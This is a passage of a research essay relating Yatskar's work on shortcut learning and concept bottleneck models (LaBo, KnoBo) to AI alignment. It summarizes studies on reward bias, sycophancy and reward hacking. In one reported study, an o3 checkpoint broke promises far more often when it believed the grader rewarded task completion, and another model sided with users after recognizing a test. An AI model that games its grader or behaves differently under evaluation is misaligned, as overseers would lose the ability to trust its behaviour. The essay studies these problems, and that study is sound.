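Goal misgeneralization happens when a model learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in new situations. In a standard example, a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) put this agent alongside a pneumonia classifier that recognized the hospital an X-ray came from rather than the disease. In both cases, a model gave the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Yatskar is concerned with failures like the X-ray classifier's.

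Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, connect shortcut learning to training on human preferences. They analyze methods such as direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For a simplified class of models, they show that an irrelevant feature can gain influence because it is more common in the preferred responses, or because it tends to accompany real quality and the model attributes some of the effect of quality to it. More data of the same kind does not reduce the model's reliance on the feature.

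Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the irrelevant feature. Like the gender-swapped sentences, these pairs teach the model to ignore the feature rather than avoid it. Moya and colleagues report that the benefit extends to large language models. A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), presents a way to choose the most useful ties when developers can train on only a limited number. This theory gives good reason to treat length bias and sycophancy as alignment problems in current models, but severe goal misgeneralization remains a prediction about future models.

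Alignment researchers had used the language of bias before. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. To simulate this, they trained strong models on answers from weak ones, hoping the strong models would use their own knowledge instead of copying the mistakes. They describe this as "a particularly difficult debiasing problem where the bias is unknown". On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on answers from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance it would have gained from correct answers.

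This resembles the problem that Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer took on in 2020, since in both cases a strong model has to avoid errors that nobody has listed. But Clark's team used a weak model to absorb patterns that the strong model should avoid, while Burns and colleagues used one to teach the strong model. Although the two fields share a problem, the 2020 method would not necessarily solve the alignment version.

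### Repairs that move the problem

Removing one bias from a reward model can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward model while penalizing long answers. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have thought the penalty had worked.

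They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a repair that removed the bias from one that moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluators know the true quality of every response. Training changes which responses the language model produces, and the fixed set may not represent the new ones. They surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to confirm success.

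Bharadwaj's study leaves the same question open, because the team tested the retrained reward models on fixed responses and did not use them to train a language model. But the trivia experiment used a simple penalty on one small model, so it is not evidence that counterexamples would have the same side effect. To find out, researchers would need to train a language model with the corrected reward model and check features that the correction did not target.

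Some corrections hold up better than this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models and found that developers had overcorrected for length bias in several newer ones, which penalized long correct answers. Their own correction finds and removes the pattern of internal activity that separates long answers from short ones. When they used the corrected reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, the chosen responses were better for four of the five models.

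Sycophancy was harder to fix. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the reward models still favored a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. The repair could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as less agreement with correct suggestions. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a superficial feature of the response cannot show whether that is the case.

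### When the unwanted strategy is sophisticated

A capable model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse.

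Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later version's behavior therefore depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

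The 2020 method is unlikely to remove such a strategy. A small model may be unable to reason about a grader, and one that can may also be able to learn the intended task, which is the case where the method failed. It was reasonable to expect that the classifiers of 2020 would rarely learn complicated shortcuts, but that assumption is much less safe for models like o3.

Naming the strategy in advance would not solve the problem either. The 2019 method learns from cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If the grader's verdict is the training signal, doing what the grader rewards is never wrong during training, so there are no such cases to learn from. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a reward-seeking model trained on counterexamples can learn that the grader now penalizes a behavior and stop showing it, while continuing to follow the grader.

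The way Yatskar's group diagnoses bias carries over better than its remedies do. Bharadwaj's team changed one feature of a response and checked whether the judge's choice changed. Højmark's team similarly altered one of a model's beliefs to see whether its behavior changed. They instilled the belief through training because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one transcript, a model that recognized the setup as a test sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

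## Concept bottlenecks: classifiers built to be read

Højmark's team had to use indirect tests because nobody can read a large network's reasons directly. Yatskar's work on interpretability by design avoids this problem in image classifiers by restricting what they can base decisions on.

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of concepts that people can read, then decides from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name and wrote it as:

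ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g turns it into concept scores, and f turns the scores into the prediction ŷ. In their main medical example, the images were knee X-rays, the ten concepts included bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the prediction was the severity of arthritis. Unlike an ordinary network, this model has concept scores that a person can correct. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and f will recalculate the severity.

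Concept bottlenecks required experts to choose the concepts and label images with them, which was expensive, and researchers generally expected the models to be less accurate than standard networks. In tests by Koh and colleagues, bottleneck models misidentified 19.9% to 24.3% of bird photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, but did slightly better than the standard network on knee X-rays.

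### LaBo: a language model writes the concepts

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022), which Yatskar co-wrote, addressed both weaknesses with a system called LaBo. The system first has the language model GPT-3 write 500 sentences describing each class, for example what an axolotl looks like. A second language model splits the sentences into short phrases, and LaBo deletes the class names so that the phrases don't reveal the class.

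LaBo then chooses a set C of phrases for each class, 50 by default, by maximizing

F(C) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum rewards distinctive phrases. To calculate D(c), the system measures how well phrase c matches the training images of each class, converts the results to shares that total one, multiplies each share by its logarithm, and adds the products. With two classes, a phrase that matches both equally scores −0.69, and one with shares of 90% and 10% scores −0.33. The second sum rewards variety. For every candidate phrase c₁, it adds the similarity φ between c₁ and the closest chosen phrase c₂, so the total is high only if the chosen set covers the whole range of candidates. The weights α and β set the balance between the two sums.

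The scores come from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP converts the image and each concept phrase into lists of numbers, and the more closely the two lists agree, the higher the score. For each class, a linear layer multiplies every concept score by a weight and adds up the results. The class with the highest total is the prediction. Before training, LaBo gives extra weight to the phrases GPT-3 wrote for each class, which helps when there are few training images.

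The team tested LaBo on 11 datasets, including everyday objects, birds, flowers, skin tumors and satellite images. They compared it with a linear probe, which applies a linear layer directly to CLIP's image features, which people can't interpret. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% and the probe 51.69%. The two were about level with four images per class, and the probe led 87.38% to 85.72% with all the training data, so GPT-3's descriptions are most useful when images are scarce.

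The evidence on readability is weaker. Yang and colleagues showed people the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept and asked which ones the concept described. People chose only 14.1% of them on average. When the phrases were selected at random instead of by the formula, the figure was 22.5%, although accuracy was lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that the formula favors specific phrases that are harder for CLIP to recognize, and that blurry images in two datasets lowered the scores. Annotators marked only 4.8% of concepts as non-visual, but some of the paper's examples are odd. One of the top three concepts for the Arctic tern is that it breeds in Greenland, Iceland and northern Russia, which a photograph of the bird can't show.

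### KnoBo: concepts from the medical literature

KnoBo applies the same approach to domain shift in medicine. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, start from the idea that image networks, even before training, extract useful features from everyday photographs but not from medical scans. To test this, they compared a simple classifier using an untrained vision transformer's features with one using raw pixels. The classifier using the transformer's features did 14.7 points better on photographs but slightly worse on X-rays.

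KnoBo is designed to supply the missing prior knowledge from text. It searches 5.5 million PubMed articles for the names of the diseases, and GPT-4 turns the passages it finds into yes-or-no questions about visible signs, such as "Is there lung opacity?" Each new question becomes a search query, and the process repeats. The final list has 150 questions. KnoBo learns to answer them from X-rays that come with doctors' reports. For each question, a language model reads about 2,000 reports and records whether each one mentions the sign, and a small classifier learns to predict the answer from the image.

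A linear layer then makes the diagnosis. A language model labels each sign as evidence for or against each disease, and training penalizes weights that don't match these labels. This discourages the classifier from using, say, a clear lung as evidence of infection just because the two coincided in the training data.

The main tests use confounded data, in which something irrelevant predicts the diagnosis. In one X-ray test, the classifier had to distinguish atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) from effusion (fluid around the lung). During training, all the images of one disease came from one collection of hospital X-rays and all the images of the other came from a different collection. The test images reversed this pairing. A vision transformer trained fully on the task learned to recognize where an X-ray came from, so its accuracy was 99.9% when the pairing matched training and 0.1% when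 it was reversed.

| What predicted the diagnosis | Transformer, same link | Transformer, reversed | KnoBo, same link | KnoBo, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.0% | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| Race | 89.4% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Age | 97.4% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| Standing or lying down | 99.7% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| Source of the X-ray | 99.9% | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |

KnoBo did much better after every reversal, but it remained useful only for sex and race. For the other three, it scored close to or below the 50% expected from guessing, so it still relied heavily on the misleading link.

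The paper's headline gain of 32.4% is the difference in percentage points between KnoBo and the fully trained transformer on reversed test images only. It is the average of a 41.8-point gain over five X-ray datasets and a 22.9-point gain over five skin datasets, though the individual skin results imply a slightly larger gain than the paper's summary. The average excludes the other ten datasets, which had no artificial link. On those, KnoBo scored 73.1% for X-rays, 0.7 points below a linear probe, and 78.1% for skin images, 6.2 points below the transformer. Yang and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a lack of doctors' reports for skin images, which forced them to train on captions written by GPT-4V.

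Most of the X-ray gain seems to come from the medical knowledge in the training data rather than from the readable design. The team also trained an ordinary network on the same concept data without making it decide through the concepts. On the reversed X-rays it scored 55.1%, compared with 58.8% for KnoBo and 17.0% for the transformer. The bottleneck was better on ordinary X-rays, however, and accounted for about half the gain on skin images. The documents had little effect on accuracy. When GPT-4 wrote the questions from memory, average accuracy on the confounded data was 1.4 points lower for X-rays and 0.1 points higher for skin. The documents' clearest benefit is that a doctor can trace each question to the passage it came from.

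### What else the scores can carry

A concept score can take many values, so it can carry more information than its name describes. If the score for "lung opacity" is always slightly higher in images from one hospital, the linear layer can use it to detect the hospital. Researchers call this leakage, and it was an early objection to the design. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues applied after-the-fact explanation methods to the learned concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) still treats leakage as a known problem.

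KnoBo's results suggest some leakage. Whether a lung has collapsed does not depend on which collection the X-ray belongs to, yet KnoBo's accuracy fell by 39 points when the link between diagnosis and source was reversed. The two groups of patients may have differed in real ways, but information about the source was probably reaching the decision through the 150 scores.

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared classifiers whose concepts were GPT-3's descriptions of birds with classifiers whose concepts were random strings of one to five English words. With 512 concepts, both classified 200 species equally well, but with 64, the random strings did far worse.

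The reason is geometric. A point's position along any two directions that aren't parallel is enough to locate it on a map, whatever the directions are called. CLIP similarly represents an image as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and each phrase's score gives the image's position along one direction. With enough phrases, the scores preserve everything CLIP recorded about the image.

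Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a version of this. They compared an ordinary linear classifier that uses all d numbers in an image's representation with one that sees only k random combinations of them. The average squared error E in copying the ordinary classifier satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and E(k) = 0 when k ≥ d

Here w is the ordinary classifier's list of weights and λ measures how much the images vary. Once there are as many random concepts as dimensions, the copy is perfect. By default, LaBo uses 10,000 concepts for the 200 birds, far more than the 768 dimensions in its version of CLIP. The proof does not apply exactly to LaBo, because it assumes that weights can be negative and LaBo's cannot. Still, high accuracy with that many concepts is poor evidence that the names mean anything. This concern applies less to KnoBo, which has only 150 concepts.

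*Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is often relevant to this debate, but it tested a classifier with no trained linear layer. The classifier compares an image with phrases such as "waffle, which has a round shape" and averages the matches. Average accuracy was 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions, 58.57% with random words and characters in their place, and 57.34% with class names alone. This suggests that averaging over many phrasings helps whether or not the descriptions make sense. It doesn't show leakage, because every phrase still contains the class name.

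Later researchers responded by using fewer concepts. Yan and colleagues searched for a small set of useful descriptions and reached 60.27% on the birds with 32 descriptions. Srivastava and colleagues limited each class to an average of five concepts. Under that limit, random concepts scored 25.37% on the birds, LaBo's scored 41.97% and Srivastava's scored 60.38%. LaBo's descriptions therefore carry useful information beyond what random concepts provide.

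The limit also makes explanations more complete. When the team removed all but the five most heavily weighted concepts per class from an unrestricted LaBo model, 81.4% of its predictions changed. A person who read only those five would usually have missed concepts that decided the prediction. But the limit does not guarantee that there is no leakage. With a different image network, random concepts reached 68.91% accuracy on the birds under the same limit, not far below the 75.79% for the team's own method.

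Even without leakage, the part of the system that produces the scores stays opaque. A reader can see that "long, slender neck" counted toward a grebe, but not how CLIP arrived at the score. Srivastava's team tried to tie scores to visible evidence by using an object detector, which has to draw a box around each feature, and discarding concepts that it never found. The detector is itself a large, opaque network. KnoBo's use of doctors' reports is a similar attempt, and overall accuracy on X-rays fell from 73.7% to 69.9% when CLIP's raw scores were used instead. Both methods give people better reasons to trust a score without explaining how the network computes it.

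### Readable rewards for language models

Classifying an X-ray requires a short list of signs and a few possible answers. A general language model has no such list, since it may have to write a poem or break into a computer system. Yatskar co-wrote a 2023 paper on concept bottlenecks for text, but it also dealt with classification. For the systems that worry alignment researchers, the reward model may be a more promising place for a bottleneck, because judging a response is closer to classification than writing one is.

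Gaebler, Isley and colleagues built a readable reward in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). Yatskar is not an author, but the paper lists Koh's design among earlier work on readable rewards, along with several studies from 2025 and 2026. The team started with Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn it into 329 specific criteria, such as overstating certainty or helping with a harmful act, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. As in LaBo, a person can inspect every weight.

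The team set the initial weights by having three open models rank responses according to the constitution, then fitting a separate set of weights to each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to the rankings of Google's Gemma 3 gave it a positive weight, and so favored it. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see this preference in the list of weights, whereas in an ordinary reward model they would have needed a test designed to look for it.

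They also added a penalty on sycophancy, used the new reward to choose the best of several candidate responses to each prompt, and trained the models on the chosen responses. Then they asked each model to rate the same piece of writing after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. In all three models, the stronger the penalty, the smaller the difference between the two ratings, though some difference remained. This held for arguments as well, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. In another version, they required every undesirable behavior to have a zero or negative weight, a stricter form of KnoBo's penalty on weights that contradict medical knowledge.

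Restricting what a reward can measure also kept out most of a bias that the team planted. They altered preference data to favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed the bias on to the language models they trained, but the readable ones passed on very little. Their criteria covered whether people were treated differently by gender, but not which gender should benefit. Gaebler and colleagues note that other criteria could still carry the bias if they correlated with it, which is the leakage problem again.

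This is the best evidence that the bottleneck idea can help with alignment, but the language model itself remains unreadable, so people can see what training rewards but not what the model has learned from it. The team also chose responses from a fixed set, which gave the models little chance to exploit gaps in the criteria. They acknowledge that any behavior missing from the criteria could be used to raise the score, and that stronger training might lead to reward hacking. Lamparth, a co-author, had found exactly this kind of displacement when penalizing long answers.

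### Explaining ordinary networks afterwards

Most interpretability research at the leading AI companies examines networks that nobody designed to be readable. Anthropic's team long hoped to understand such networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

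Lindsey's reasons for studying a model's internal activity apply to systems that concept bottlenecks cannot yet cover. Newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's words may miss more. Anthropic also has to investigate real misbehavior, including attacks on outside computer systems, which often depends on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted. Investigators can use a tool that inspects internal activity on the model that caused the incident, but a bottleneck helps only if it was there from the start.

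Yang and colleagues object that an explanation produced afterwards may be incomplete or may not match the network's actual computation. LaBo has an advantage here because its decision depends only on the listed scores. But people still have to check that each score means what its name suggests, and researchers who label patterns of activity inside an ordinary network face the same task. The two approaches can also be combined, as when Margeloiu's team used after-the-fact methods to find faults in bottleneck models.

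### Applying the three definitions

KnoBo easily fits the broad definition of safety work because it aims to stop medical classifiers from failing when the hospital or the patients change. LaBo fits less clearly. It is meant to help people see why a model fails in high-stakes uses, which is a safety aim, but most of the paper is about accuracy.

Under the definition limited to catastrophe, neither classifier counts as safety work on its own, for the same reasons that the gender-bias studies don't. The readable reward model comes closer because it changes what a language model is trained to do. Its experiments covered sycophancy, political slant, gender bias and the balance between helpful and harmful answers, but none involved a model trying to escape control.

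Under the definition that separates safety from capability, KnoBo has a stronger case than LaBo as safety work. KnoBo lost accuracy on familiar data but gained much more on reversed data, so it was not simply a better classifier. LaBo's best-known result, the 11.7-point lead with one image per class, is a gain in capability. Its case as safety work has to rest on readability, where the random-word tests and its own human ratings are least favorable.
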